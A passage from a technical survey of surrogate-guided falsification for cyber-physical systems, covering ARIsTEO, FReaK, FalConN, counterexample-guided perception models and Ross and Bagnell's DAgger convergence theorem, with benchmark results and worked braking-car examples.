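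They also report that ARIsTEO took 31% less time on average. These times were calculated from the timings, for the same number of rounds on the satellite model. The overall averages, roughly 19 and 25 hours, differ by only about 24%.

In a small satellite study, Menghi and colleagues tested three requirements supplied by LuxSpace, each with a wide and a narrow range of temperatures. The mildest requirement was that the satellite's orientation never differ from its target by more than 2 degrees in 24 hours. The other two were variants whose violation would be more serious. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six cases, in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo, given four hours on the two more serious requirements, found none.

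However, four hours is only enough for two or three simulations, so S-TaLiRo had hardly begun to search. Every violation ARIsTEO found came in its first round, with no false alarms, so it never had to refit the surrogate. The study is good evidence that a surrogate built from one run can help find real failures of a slow simulator, but it did not test refitting the surrogate after false alarms.

### FReaK: linear equations in more variables

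FReaK also fits linear equations, but first adds variables so that the equations can better capture nonlinear behavior. Suppose that every second a car loses a tenth of its speed *v* and its brakes heat up by *kv*². The brake temperature *T* then depends on the square of the speed, which no linear equation in *v* and *T* can express. Adding *w* = *v*² as a third variable makes all the equations linear: each second, *v* falls to 0.9*v*, *w* falls to 0.81*w*, and *T* rises by *kw*.

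This kind of model is called a Koopman model. For most systems, no short list of extra variables makes the equations exactly linear, so the model is an approximation. In *Reachability of Koopman Linearized Systems Using Random Fourier Feature Observables*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) identify making it accurate enough as one of the two main difficulties. FReaK uses up to 20 random Fourier features as the extra variables. These are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the original variables. A separate tool chooses their number and other settings automatically. *AutoKoopman*, the paper that presents the tool, reports that results depend heavily on these choices.

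A linear surrogate can be searched much more effectively. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues explain in *Reachability of black-box nonlinear systems after koopman operator linearization* that one can often compute all the states a linear system can reach, even with many variables. FReaK, introduced by Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, computes these states and then looks for the least robust path among them. To break an "always" requirement, for instance, a path has to break it at some particular moment. FReaK represents choices like this with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Everything else is linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. The solver finds the surrogate's worst path directly, whereas S-TaLiRo samples the surrogate and may miss that path.

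FReaK then replays the path's start state and inputs on the simulator. If the resulting run satisfies the requirement, FReaK adds it to the training data, retrains the Koopman model and solves the problem again.

As Bak and colleagues describe it, FReaK replays the least robust path even if its robustness is positive, meaning the surrogate predicts no violation, so the replay can expose failures the surrogate missed. For example, with the straight-line surrogate and starting speeds of up to 23 m/s, the least robust start is 23 m/s, where the surrogate predicts a margin of 2.5 m. A loop like FReaK's replays that start and finds the crash. ARIsTEO's published algorithm has no separate step for a surrogate that contains no violation.

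Bak and colleagues tested FReaK on the 19 benchmarks of a 2022 competition. On 16 of them, it needed fewer simulations on average than any tool in the competition. It also reliably found violations on three benchmarks where no earlier tool had done so consistently.

These figures count simulations, not the solver's time, which can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, call this the bottleneck. They expressed robustness without such variables and weighted the fit to compensate for errors in the surrogate. Both computing time and the number of simulations fell. A slow solver may still be worth using when one simulation takes 84 minutes.

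### When random testing does better

ARIsTEO looks weaker in the annual ARCH-COMP competition, where each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list three requirements for the automatic transmission on which uniform random testing succeeded in every trial and ARIsTEO in none.

The first, AT6b, requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. To violate it, a car has to gain speed quickly without revving high. AT6c has the same form, but the speed must stay below 65 for the first 20 seconds. AT6abc combines both with a third requirement of the same kind.

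ARIsTEO's team used a linear ARX surrogate, the form shown earlier. They reported using the same form in the two previous years (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*; Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO 2024 | ARIsTEO 2025 | ARIsTEO 2026 | FReaK 2025 |
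|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT6b | 10 (251) | 5 (591) | 5 (397) | 0 | 10 (6) |
| AT6c | 10 (185) | 10 (329) | 10 (277) | 0 | 10 (6) |
| AT6abc | 10 (59) | 10 (350) | 10 (277) | 0 | 10 (6) |

The organisers do not explain the zeros, but the surrogate's form may be the cause. With a steady throttle and no brake, if a linear ARX model settles, its engine speed and car speed are both proportional to the throttle, so the ratio between them is always the same. In a car with gears, this ratio changes at every shift, and the car violates AT6b by shifting up early. A linear surrogate cannot represent these changes, and refitting it only gives a better average over all the gears.

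As with a network, one more run may barely change the fit, and ARIsTEO's algorithm does not exclude inputs it has already replayed. The search could therefore keep returning to nearly the same false alarm until the budget runs out. This would explain how a guided search can do worse than a random one. About one random input in 250 violates AT6b, so 1,500 random replays would almost certainly include a violation, but guided replays would find none if they all fell in one harmless region.

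But the form cannot fully explain the failures, because ARIsTEO succeeded with it before. If ARIsTEO still had an even chance of succeeding on AT6b, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand times, and on AT6c it had not failed in twenty earlier trials. Something else must have changed in 2026, perhaps the software or its settings. The shape of the inputs may also matter, since the teams could choose it in these trials. In a second set of trials with a prescribed shape, ARIsTEO succeeded four times out of ten on AT6b in 2026 and six times on each of the others. Random testing again succeeded every time. The third zero, on AT6abc, may not be separate evidence, because wherever ARIsTEO succeeded in 2025 and 2026, its figures for AT6abc are identical to those for AT6c.

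A linear surrogate can also do well when gears matter. Another requirement, AT54, is that the car stays in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The gear is a whole number from 1 to 4, which a linear equation represents poorly, but ARIsTEO found a violation in all ten trials in 2026, while random testing found one in only three.

AT6b may be difficult partly because of how its robustness is calculated. The robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the peak car speed in the first 8 seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm, the robustness is 400 whether the car reaches 45 or 55. The search therefore gets no information about the car's speed until the engine is almost below its limit. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem when they describe ForeSee, a tool designed to avoid it. Random testing is unaffected because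 it ignores robustness. Ψ-TaLiRo, which minimises ordinary robustness on the simulator itself, still succeeded on AT6b in nine trials of ten, so the scale problem alone does not explain the zeros.

The surrogate's form may help explain why ARIsTEO never beat random testing on these requirements in any of the three years. FReaK's equations are also linear, but it needed about six simulations. This suggests that the problem is having too few variables rather than linearity. However, FReaK also has a better search, and the competition did not test the two differences separately.

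One of FReaK's hard cases was a benchmark with five cars in a line, where every gap must stay above 7.5 for the first 50 seconds. With inputs of its own choosing, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 111 simulations on average. When inputs had to stay constant for five seconds at a time, it succeeded in seven trials, which took 1,724 simulations on average, more than the official limit. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

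In the 2024 competition, NNFal used a neural surrogate without retraining it. It trained the network on simulations in advance. After a false alarm, it added a constraint to the requirement to exclude that counterexample and searched the same network again. It found a violation of AT6c in one trial of ten. For a simple speed limit that random testing never broke, it found violations in two trials of ten. It needed at most three simulations on average for these, but that count excludes the runs used to train the network.

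## A neural model of a levitating magnet: the loop with all three levels

NNFal searched the same network throughout. FalConN, a tool by Kötz and colleagues, instead trains a new network after every false alarm and searches a set of formulas fitted to that network. The formulas take the place of the abstraction, so the loop has all three levels: formulas, network and target system.

The target system is a magnet floating above a coil. A neural controller sets the current in the coil to bring the magnet to a reference position, and the tester chooses how the reference changes over time. The magnet exists only as a Simulink model, one of the benchmarks in Khandait and colleagues' competition. FalConN learns the magnet and its controller as a single system that takes a reference and returns a position.

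### From recorded runs to formulas

The network in FalConN is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), so it predicts how fast the state is changing instead of the next state. For the magnet, it takes the position, speed and reference and returns the acceleration. A numerical solver starts from the initial state, uses the predicted acceleration to move the state forward a little, and repeats this until the end of the run. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error between the resulting path and the recorded one.

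Engineers who know part of the physics can add it as a fixed term, so that the network only has to learn the rest:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*_known(*x*, *u*) + *f*_network(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the state and *u* is the input. Kötz and colleagues set the known part to zero in their experiment to keep the comparison with other tools fair. Their network has only two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 neurons.

The next step is symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that gives the same rates of change as the network. A genetic algorithm searches for the best-fitting formulas, which may use the four arithmetic operations, sines, cosines and exponentials. Kötz and colleagues left out logarithms and square roots because the later search might try values for which these are undefined, and crash. The network can supply as many data points as the regression needs, including for states that no recorded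 run visited.

A formula can match the rates of change closely and still predict the path poorly, because small errors add up over a run. FalConN therefore chooses between candidate formulas by simulating whole recorded runs. In one case, a formula with complexity 30 (roughly, the number of terms and operators) matched the rates best, but one with complexity 23 predicted the paths better.

### Computing the worst input

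FalConN then looks for the input that makes the formulas violate the requirement most severely. This is an optimal control problem. The unknowns are the inputs *u*₀, *u*₁, … and the states *x*₁, *x*₂, … at fixed time steps of length *h*, and the solver minimises robustness subject to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + (*h*/2)·(*f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁, *u*ₖ₊₁))

where *f* stands for the formulas. The equation moves the state forward using the average of the rates at the two ends of each step. Because the states are unknowns too, the solver adjusts the whole path at once, and until it converges, the path may not obey the equation.

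The solver, SNOPT, works by following slopes, but robustness is made up of minimums and maximums, which have kinks. Kötz and colleagues replace each with a smooth approximation. For the minimum of *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, they use

−(1/*k*)·ln(e^(−*k·a*₁) + … + e^(−*k·a*ₘ))

A larger *k* makes the approximation more accurate but harder to optimise. They chose *k* = 2, which is quite coarse for this magnet because its position varies by only a few units. For example, two safe margins of 0.1 each combine into a smoothed minimum of −0.25, which looks like a violation. Smoothed maximums err in the other direction, so the errors can partly cancel in a requirement that contains both.

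FalConN replays the resulting input on the target system. If the run satisfies the requirement, FalConN adds it to the data, trains a new network from scratch on everything collected so far, and fits new formulas. As published, the algorithm does not check that the predicted robustness is negative before it replays an input. Like FReaK, it can therefore find a failure that its model did not predict.

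### Three requirements and ten runs

The first requirement is that whenever the magnet is further from the reference than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must come back within that distance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second. The second replaces 3% with 4%, which makes it harder to violate. The third describes the first three seconds of a run in which the reference stays close to 2. The magnet must first rise above 3.2 and then settle around 2.

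Kötz and colleagues repeated the search ten times for each requirement, with at most ten runs of the target system each time. The table gives the number of successful repetitions out of ten, with the average number of runs per success in brackets. The figures for FReaK come from the 2024 competition, where the limit was 1,500 runs.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, own choice of input shape | FReaK, prescribed input shape |
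|---|---|---|---|
| Settles to within 3% | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) |
| Settles to within 4% | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |
| Rises, then settles around 2 | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

FalConN found violations of both settling requirements within four iterations every time. On the third requirement, the average of 4.8 runs leaves out the four repetitions that used up their budget without finding a violation. Counting those, FalConN needed about 69 runs for six successes, or between 11 and 12 per success, which is still far fewer than FReaK needed.

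However, the tools did not search the same inputs. For the settling requirements, the competition rules put jumps in the reference at least three seconds apart, which gives the magnet just enough time to settle for two seconds and hold for one. The prescribed shape is stricter, with three constant segments in 40 seconds. Kötz and colleagues let FalConN change the reference at every time step, which was 0.2 seconds for these two requirements, and they report that the inputs it found change rapidly. If the reference jumps between 1 and 3 at least once a second, no controller can keep the magnet close to it for a full second. Such an input violates the requirement as written, but an engineer would learn little from it. The third requirement is a better test in this respect, because it limits the magnet's position and not its distance from a moving reference. It is also the one on which FalConN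 sometimes failed.

The predictions were good. In one example, the solver predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the replay gave −2.014, so the prediction was about 6% too low. An error in this direction is expected, because a solver that looks for the lowest predicted robustness tends to find inputs where the model errs on the low side, but one example does not establish a pattern.

### Finding the level that caused a false alarm

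When a replay does not reproduce a predicted violation, FalConN always adds data, but the error may lie outside the network. The formulas may not match the network, the time steps may be too long, the smoothing may be too coarse, or the solver may have stopped before it converged.

An engineer could find the cause by running the same input through every level and comparing neighbouring results:

| Comparison | What a large difference points to | Remedy |
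|---|---|---|
| Smoothed and exact robustness of the solver's path | Smoothing | A larger *k* |
| The solver's path and an accurate simulation of the formulas | Time steps, or a solver that did not converge | Shorter steps, or a new starting guess |
| The formulas and the network | Symbolic fit | More samples from the network, or longer formulas |
| The network and the target system | Network | New data, or a different network |

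Suppose the braking car really stops after 33 m, but the formulas predict 42 m and therefore a crash. If the network predicts 34 m, the formulas are wrong and the network is nearly right. If the network also predicts 42 m, the formulas reproduce it correctly and the network needs retraining. All four comparisons are worth making even after one finds an error, because errors at different levels can cancel. For example, if the network predicts 42 m and the formulas predict 33 m, the formulas match the real car only because their error offsets the network's.

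Only the last comparison needs a run of the target system. FalConN could make the other three before each replay, much as the general loop tests an abstract path on the network first. If the network predicts no violation for an input, refitting the formulas takes some computing time but no run of the system. For LuxSpace's satellite model, skipping the replay would save 84 minutes, but that replay might have revealed a failure that the network did not predict.

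Kötz and colleagues write that when FalConN needed more than one iteration in the magnet experiment, the most common cause was a solver that terminated unsuccessfully. New data does not address this directly, but it can help by accident, because a new network leads to new formulas and a new starting guess, from which the solver may converge. Restarting the solver from another guess might have worked as well without using a run, but Kötz and colleagues did not test this. Because the network was rarely the problem, the experiment provides little evidence about whether retraining on false alarms corrects it. ARIsTEO's satellite study also lacked this evidence.

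Even when the network is wrong, more data may not correct it. The network may be too small, training may have stopped too early, or the outcome may depend on something that the state leaves out, like the wet road. One quick test is to use the retrained network to simulate the run it was just trained on. If it still gets that run wrong, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to help. If it gets that run right but the next one wrong, it probably needs more data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026) trained neural ODEs on noisy data from two damped oscillating systems. The networks predicted runs from new conditions well, provided that these runs behaved similarly to the training data. A search for the worst input may find runs that behave differently.

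### Accidental successes and validation data

Sometimes the solver fails to converge, but its input still violates the requirement on the target system. Kötz and colleagues call this a fluke. They add the run to the data but do not count it as a counterexample, and the search continues. Excluding flukes makes sense when measuring how well the method works, because random inputs also violate the requirement sometimes. But a tester has no reason to continue after a fluke, because it is a confirmed failure. FalConN may therefore have found real failures more often than the 6 times out of 10 counted for the third requirement.

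Kötz and colleagues also depart from usual practice by training on all the recorded paths and stopping after a fixed number of steps. To avoid overfitting, people normally hold back some of the data for validation and stop training when the error on it begins to rise. Kötz and colleagues don't do this because each recorded path requires a run, and a repetition has only ten.

This leaves FalConN without a measure of overfitting, but the replays could provide one without extra runs. When FalConN replays an input, the network has not yet been trained on the result, so the difference between its prediction and the measured path is a fair test of the network on that input. This test is harder than ordinary validation because the solver picked the input for its extreme prediction. FalConN could record the difference and then train on the run as before.

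### Removing the formulas

The follow-up, *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, 2026), drops the symbolic level and optimises the input directly through the network, which removes one source of false alarms. To handle systems that switch between modes, it also learns a separate neural ODE for each mode and a boundary at which the system switches. A single smooth network would have trouble with such jumps, however much data it was trained on.

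They tested it on the competition's line of five cars, with 20 runs per search and five repetitions. For four of the six requirements, it found a violation every time, after 3.4 to 10.6 runs on average. These four were fairly easy, since random testing also found violations in every trial, after 12 to 37 runs on average. For the other two, the new method found a violation in one of ten attempts.

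Kötz and Åkesson describe the method as sound but not complete. "Sound" here means that every reported failure really happens on the target system, which the replay ensures. The method is not complete because it can still miss failures. For CEGAR, "sound" means instead that a verdict of "safe" is correct.

Two of their choices affect whether a false alarm can come back. First, they train on only the last five runs, partly to save time. After five more runs, the data that corrected an old false alarm is no longer in the training set, so the network may predict it again. Second, they choose the solver's starting guess from a random batch of inputs. To favour inputs that are both risky and new, they divide each input's predicted robustness by its distance from the inputs already tried and take the lowest result. This works while the predicted robustness is positive. When it is negative, a larger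 distance brings the result closer to zero, so the printed formula favours inputs close to those already tried.

### Refitting on failures of the target system

FalConN collects data where its model predicts the worst outcome. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2021), Ghosh, Pant and colleagues instead search the target system, a driving simulator, for failures and refit their surrogate on those failures. Their goal is to design a safe controller. The surrogate replaces the car's perception software, which estimates distances from camera images.

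In each round, a program first finds controller settings that are safe on the surrogate. VerifAI, a testing tool, then searches the simulator for runs in which this controller fails. The last step refits the surrogate to all the failures found so far. It groups the recorded states into clusters, draws a box around each cluster, and fits an upper and a lower bound on the perception error inside the box. Outside the boxes, the surrogate models perception as perfect.

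In one of the two case studies, a car has to stop before some traffic cones without braking so sharply that the car behind hits it. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the controller relies on this estimate only when it is below a threshold, initially 25 m. VerifAI found runs in which the estimate was below 25 m although the cones were much further away, so the car braked too early and the car behind ran into it. After one refit, the few remaining failures all involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. After another refit, the threshold fell to 16.5 m, and VerifAI found no more failures. The final surrogate used 40 counterexamples.

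The surrogate's state contains only distance and speed, not colour. It accounts for the effect of colour by predicting a range of estimates for each state, wide enough to include those for both confusing and ordinary colours. A network that predicts a single value would have to average these estimates, as the braking car's network did with wet and dry roads.

All the failures in this loop are real failures of the simulated car that the surrogate had missed, since the controller was safe on the surrogate. The loop therefore corrects missed failures, which FalConN finds only by chance. In the other case study, on lane keeping, Ghosh and colleagues note that the failures were corner cases absent from uniformly random data, so exploration data alone might not have exposed them. However, every step of the search needs a run of the target system, which would rule the method out for a simulator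 as slow as LuxSpace's.

Their loop also has a stopping rule that FalConN lacks. If the refitted surrogate is the same as the previous one, the loop stops and reports failure, since it would lead to the same controller and the same failures. FalConN could not use this rule directly, because a network trained from scratch rarely reaches the same weights twice. It would have to compare predictions instead, for example by checking whether the new network still predicts a violation for the input that was just replayed.

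## Repeated model fitting for a simulated helicopter: a convergence theorem

Even when retraining removes a false alarm, it can make other predictions worse. The linear surrogate for stopping distance is a simple case. An engineer first fits it to real stops from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, then adds a real stop from 25 m/s and fits it again:

| Speed (m/s) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
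| Real stopping distance (m) | 2.1 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 33.3 | 52.1 |
| First line (m) | 0.0 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 41.7 |
| Second line (m) | −2.1 | 10.4 | 22.9 | 35.4 | 47.9 |

The error at 25 m/s falls from 10.4 to 4.2 m, but the errors at 5 and 15 m/s double. When a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes 22 m from an obstacle, the first line correctly predicts that it will stop in time, but the second predicts a crash, so the new run has created a false alarm.

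An old false alarm can also come back. Suppose the model is a single number, the deceleration *a*, and there are two requirements. On a dry road, a car braking from 20 m/s must stop before an obstacle 40 m ahead. On a wet road, it must not brake harder than 5 m/s², so that the car behind has time to react. The real car satisfies both requirements, because it brakes at 6 m/s² on the dry road and 4 m/s² on the wet one.

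A model with *a* = 4 predicts a crash on the dry road. The value measured in the replay is 6, so an engineer who retrains on only the latest run sets *a* to 6. The model then predicts that the car brakes too hard on the wet road. The value measured in that replay is 4, so the engineer sets *a* back to 4, and the loop alternates between these two false alarms forever.

If the engineer keeps all the runs, *a* is the average of the measurements so far: 6, 5, 5.33, 5, 5.2, 5 and so on. It settles at 5, but every prediction is still wrong by about 1 m/s², and the false alarms continue. When *a* is above 5, the model predicts braking that is too hard for the wet road. When *a* is exactly 5, it predicts a stopping distance of 40 m, which is just too long for the dry road.

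*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses the same example on a scale from 0 to 1. Performative prediction is the study of models that influence the data later used to retrain them. A credit risk model does this when applicants adapt to it. The model in a counterexample loop also does this, because it determines which inputs the tester replays.

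"The loop converges" can therefore mean at least three things. The parameters may settle, as *a* did at 5. The false alarms may stop, as they did for the car's network after the dry-track replay, although that network then missed the crash in the rain. Or the predictions may become accurate in the situations that matter. A tester mainly needs accurate predictions, and a network can provide them even if its weights change in every round of training.

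### Half exploration, half replays

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result about model accuracy in the states that matter for control. They look for a good policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each state. An engineer who does not know the system's dynamics fits a model to recorded data and computes the policy with the lowest cost in that model. But this policy may take the real system into states that are rare in the data, where the model is inaccurate.

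Their algorithm extends DAgger, an earlier method for imitating an expert, and they use the same name for it. It collects transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state:

```
M ← initial world model
D ← no data

repeat N times:
    π ← policy with the lowest cost in M
    repeat m times:
        with probability 1/2:
            t ← a transition from the exploration data source
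        otherwise:
            t ← a transition from running π on the target system
        D ← D + t
    M ← model fitted to all of D

return the best π so far, or a random choice among all of them
```

The exploration data may come from a human expert, or from states near a path the engineer wants the system to follow. When the algorithm runs π, it stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and keeps only the last transition. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less, by giving a cost *k* steps later a weight of γ^*k*. Stopping at random gives each step the same relative weight in the data as it has in the discounted cost. With γ = 0.9, a run lasts ten steps on average.

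### What the theorem guarantees

Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of policy π on the target system, with later costs discounted. Theorem 4.1 compares the policies from the loop with any other policy π′:

*J*(best) ≤ *J*(average) ≤ *J*(π′) + ε_opt + *c*·*H*·(ε_model + ε_regret)

"Average" refers to the policy that picks one of the *N* policies at random before each run. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
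|---|---|
| ε_opt | How much better π′ does than the computed policies, in the models for which they were computed, on average |
| *c* | Coverage ratio: the largest factor by which π′ visits any state and action more often than the exploration data do |
| *H* | γ*C*/(1−γ)², where *C* is the range of costs in one step |
| ε_model | Model-class error: the average error, on all the data collected, of the best single model in the class |
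| ε_regret | Average regret of the fitting procedure |

For example, if π′ spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up a hundredth of the exploration data, *c* is at least 10.

Each model is scored on the batch collected after it was fitted. Regret is the average amount by which these scores are worse than those of the best single fixed model, chosen at the end using all the data. A procedure is no-regret if this average goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the data. Refitting to all the data collected so far, with a suitable penalty on large parameters, is no-regret for many simple models.

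Low regret alone does not guarantee an accurate model. In the example with two roads, regret goes to zero as *a* approaches 5, because no other single number would have done better, but ε_model stays large because no single number fits both roads. Ross and Bagnell call their result agnostic because it does not assume that the true system is in the model class, though it still needs some model in the class to be accurate on the data.

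They also prove a bound for engineers who collect all their data in advance and fit the model once. This bound replaces *c* with the average of two coverage ratios, one for π′ and one for the learned policy. The engineers can't know the learned policy when they choose the data, and the data will probably cover it badly. If the model underestimates costs in a region with little data, the optimiser will choose a policy that goes there. The safest choice is often to explore all states and actions equally, but then the ratio can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a policy that keeps repeating one action in one state has a ratio of 4,000. The bound is tight, meaning that the loss is this large in some cases.

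### Why running the learned policy removes one ratio

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, set out the main steps behind results of this kind. Write *Ĵ*(π) for the cost of π in the model. The difference in real cost between the learned policy and π′ then splits into three parts:

*J*(π) − *J*(π′) = [*Ĵ*(π) − *Ĵ*(π′)] + [*J*(π) − *Ĵ*(π)] + [*Ĵ*(π′) − *J*(π′)]

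The first bracket is small if the optimiser has succeeded, because π is supposed to be the optimal policy in the model. This gives the term ε_opt.

The other two brackets each compare one policy's cost on the target system with its cost in the model. By the standard simulation lemma, this difference depends only on the model's one-step errors in the states that the policy visits on the target system. Half of the next batch comes from the states that π visits. The algorithm never runs π′, but the exploration half of the batch covers the states that π′ visits, at worst *c* times less often than π′ does. The model's error on the new batch therefore bounds both brackets, with *c* as a multiplier.

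Model error here is the *L*₁ distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of their absolute differences and lies between 0 and 2. Total future costs in the model differ by at most *C*/(1−γ), so an *L*₁ error of ε changes the expected future cost by at most ε/2 times that range. The simulation lemma multiplies this bound by γ/(1−γ) to account for the number of steps at which errors can occur, which gives *H*ε/2. Each source supplies only half of the batch, which introduces a factor of 2 that cancels the 1/2.

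All this holds for one round. The model changes between rounds, but by the definition of regret, its error averaged over *N* rounds is at most ε_model + ε_regret.

If an engineer collects all the data in advance, the data may contain nothing like the states that π visits. The second bracket then needs its own coverage ratio.

### Applying the theorem to counterexamples

Ross and Bagnell's theorem applies to counterexamples if one writes the search for failures as a control problem, although they do not discuss this use. The policy is then an attack whose first action chooses the start state and whose later actions are the inputs. Every step adds a penalty of 1 until the system enters a failure state, which it never leaves and where further steps add no penalty. The policy with the lowest total penalty in the model is the one that causes a predicted failure as quickly and reliably as possible,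 and running it on the target system is a replay.

With a discount of 0.9, the total cost lies between 0 and 10, and a run with no failure has a total cost of 10. The cost of one step has a range of 1, so *H* is 0.9/0.1² = 90. If *c* is 10 and the two error terms sum to 0.001, the last term of the bound is 10 · 90 · 0.001 = 0.9.

Suppose that some attack always makes the target system fail after five steps, which gives it a cost of 4.1. If the search always finds the worst path in the model, the loop's own attacks have an average cost of at most 5.0 when replayed, so at least half of the replays must end in a confirmed failure rather than a false alarm.

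A long series of false alarms therefore means that either the target system has no reliable, quick failure that the exploration data cover well, or one of the error terms is still large. An error term may be large because the search is poor, there were too few rounds, or no model in the class fits the data. If no model fits, Ross and Bagnell advise using a better model class. The same remedy applies to the car with two roads, where adding a variable for the road surface would help but more replays would not.

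However, the bound quickly becomes useless as failures take longer to develop. With a discount of 0.9, a failure after 50 steps scores 9.95, almost the same as no failure. Raising the discount to 0.99 makes later failures count, but also raises *H* to 9,900. With the same model error and coverage ratio, the bound then allows a loss of 99 out of a possible 100.

Coverage is just as demanding. If random exploration reaches a failure only about once in a million attempts, the coverage ratio is about a million, and even with a discount of 0.9 the model error has to be below roughly one ten-millionth for the bound to mean anything. If the exploration data contain no wet roads at all, the ratio for a crash in the rain is infinite. (The same problem arises when a whole rule of the system never shows up in the data.)

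An error of 0.001 is also very small in physical terms. If random disturbances give the car's next speed a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the model's average prediction can be off by only about 0.0001 m/s. Without noise, the *L*₁ distance is 2, its maximum, for every wrong prediction, whether the prediction is off by a centimetre or ten metres. For a continuous system, the theorem is therefore more useful for choosing which data to collect than for producing numbers for a safety report.

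The theorem requires half of the data to come from exploration, and most of the tools described so far do not meet this requirement. ARIsTEO starts with one run and then adds only replays, so after nine false alarms exploration data make up a tenth of its total.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested their algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The first task was to hover while random forces pushed the helicopter. The second added a delay of one time step before the controls took effect. The world model was linear and used only the current state, so it could not represent this delay. The third task was an aerobatic manoeuvre called a nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter had to circle a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. For this task, they fitted a separate linear model for each time step.

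They tried three sources of exploration data: states and actions near the desired path, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with noise added to the controls. The expert was a program computed from the simulator's true equations. For hovering, each method collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, each method collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. They repeated everything 20 times.

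DAgger learned to fly well on every task, whichever of the three sources of exploration data it used. Fitting a model only to exploration data gave worse results, and on each hovering task it worked well with just one of the sources. Being less dependent on the source may be the main practical benefit of mixing in the learned policy's own runs, since an engineer rarely knows in advance which exploration data will be good.

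DAgger also ended up hovering better than the expert. The expert's controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate close to the hovering position, but random forces kept pushing the helicopter further away. DAgger's linear model wasn't accurate everywhere either, but DAgger fitted it to the states the helicopter actually visited, so it was more accurate there.

### The plateau without continued exploration

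The experiments included an older method from *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005). It first fits a model to a teacher's demonstrations. It then runs only the policy that is best in the current model, adds the results to the data and refits, repeating this until the policy is about as good as the teacher. This is much closer to an ordinary counterexample loop, because all data after the demonstrations come from running policies chosen with the model.

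On the hovering tasks, this method improved the first policy and then reached a plateau. On the funnel, it improved performance only slightly.

Yet Abbeel and Ng had proved that their method works, and their proof also explains when false alarms must end. Given enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's performance accurately, and the policy chosen in each round performs at least as well as the teacher in the model. If the policy does worse than the teacher on the real system, the model's estimate of its performance must have been too high. The run must then have visited states and actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly, so it provides data about them. This can happen only a limited number of times if there are finitely many states and actions, or finitely many coefficients in a linear model. The number of states limits the corrections in L* in a similar way.

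The argument assumes that the true system is in the model class, so that more data about a badly predicted state eventually make the prediction good. The linear helicopter model did not satisfy this assumption. When no model is right everywhere, reducing errors in some states means accepting errors in others, and the states with the most data have the most influence on the fit. After 50 rounds of 100 transitions, the expert's data were 2% of the total. Ross and Bagnell warn that these data can then have almost no effect on the fit, so they keep exploration data at half of every batch.

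Even where the assumption holds, the proof requires an impractical number of demonstrations. For a system with ten states, two actions and ten steps per run, where each step earns at most one point, it requires more than ten trillion demonstrations to come within one point of the teacher with 95% confidence. Worst-case proofs usually require much more data than real tasks need, but this example shows that a polynomial bound can still be very large.

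Abbeel and Ng had a good safety reason to avoid exploration. Their first helicopter crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of flight by moving the sticks through their full range, and the rotor head broke apart in the air. A policy designed to fly well is usually gentler. A counterexample loop lacks this advantage because its replays are designed to cause failures. On a physical machine, both halves of the data may be dangerous to collect, which is a strong reason to run the loop on a detailed simulator first.

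### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers the best policy and the average policy, but not the last one. Ross and Bagnell can show that the last policy is nearly as good as the average only if successive policies come to visit similar states, which they do not guarantee. The last policy still did well in the helicopter experiments. The distinction hardly matters when the aim is to find a failure, because the loop can stop at the first confirmed one. It matters more to someone who wants to plan with the final world model, which the theorem does not cover.

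The basic theorem also assumes that the fitting procedure can measure each model's expected error exactly, which would take infinitely many samples per round. Using *m* transitions in each of *N* rounds typically adds an error proportional to √(log(1/δ)/(*Nm*)), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Ignoring constant factors, bringing this error below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about three million transitions. A single run of LuxSpace's satellite model records almost that many samples, but successive samples are not independent, and the algorithm keeps only one transition from each run.

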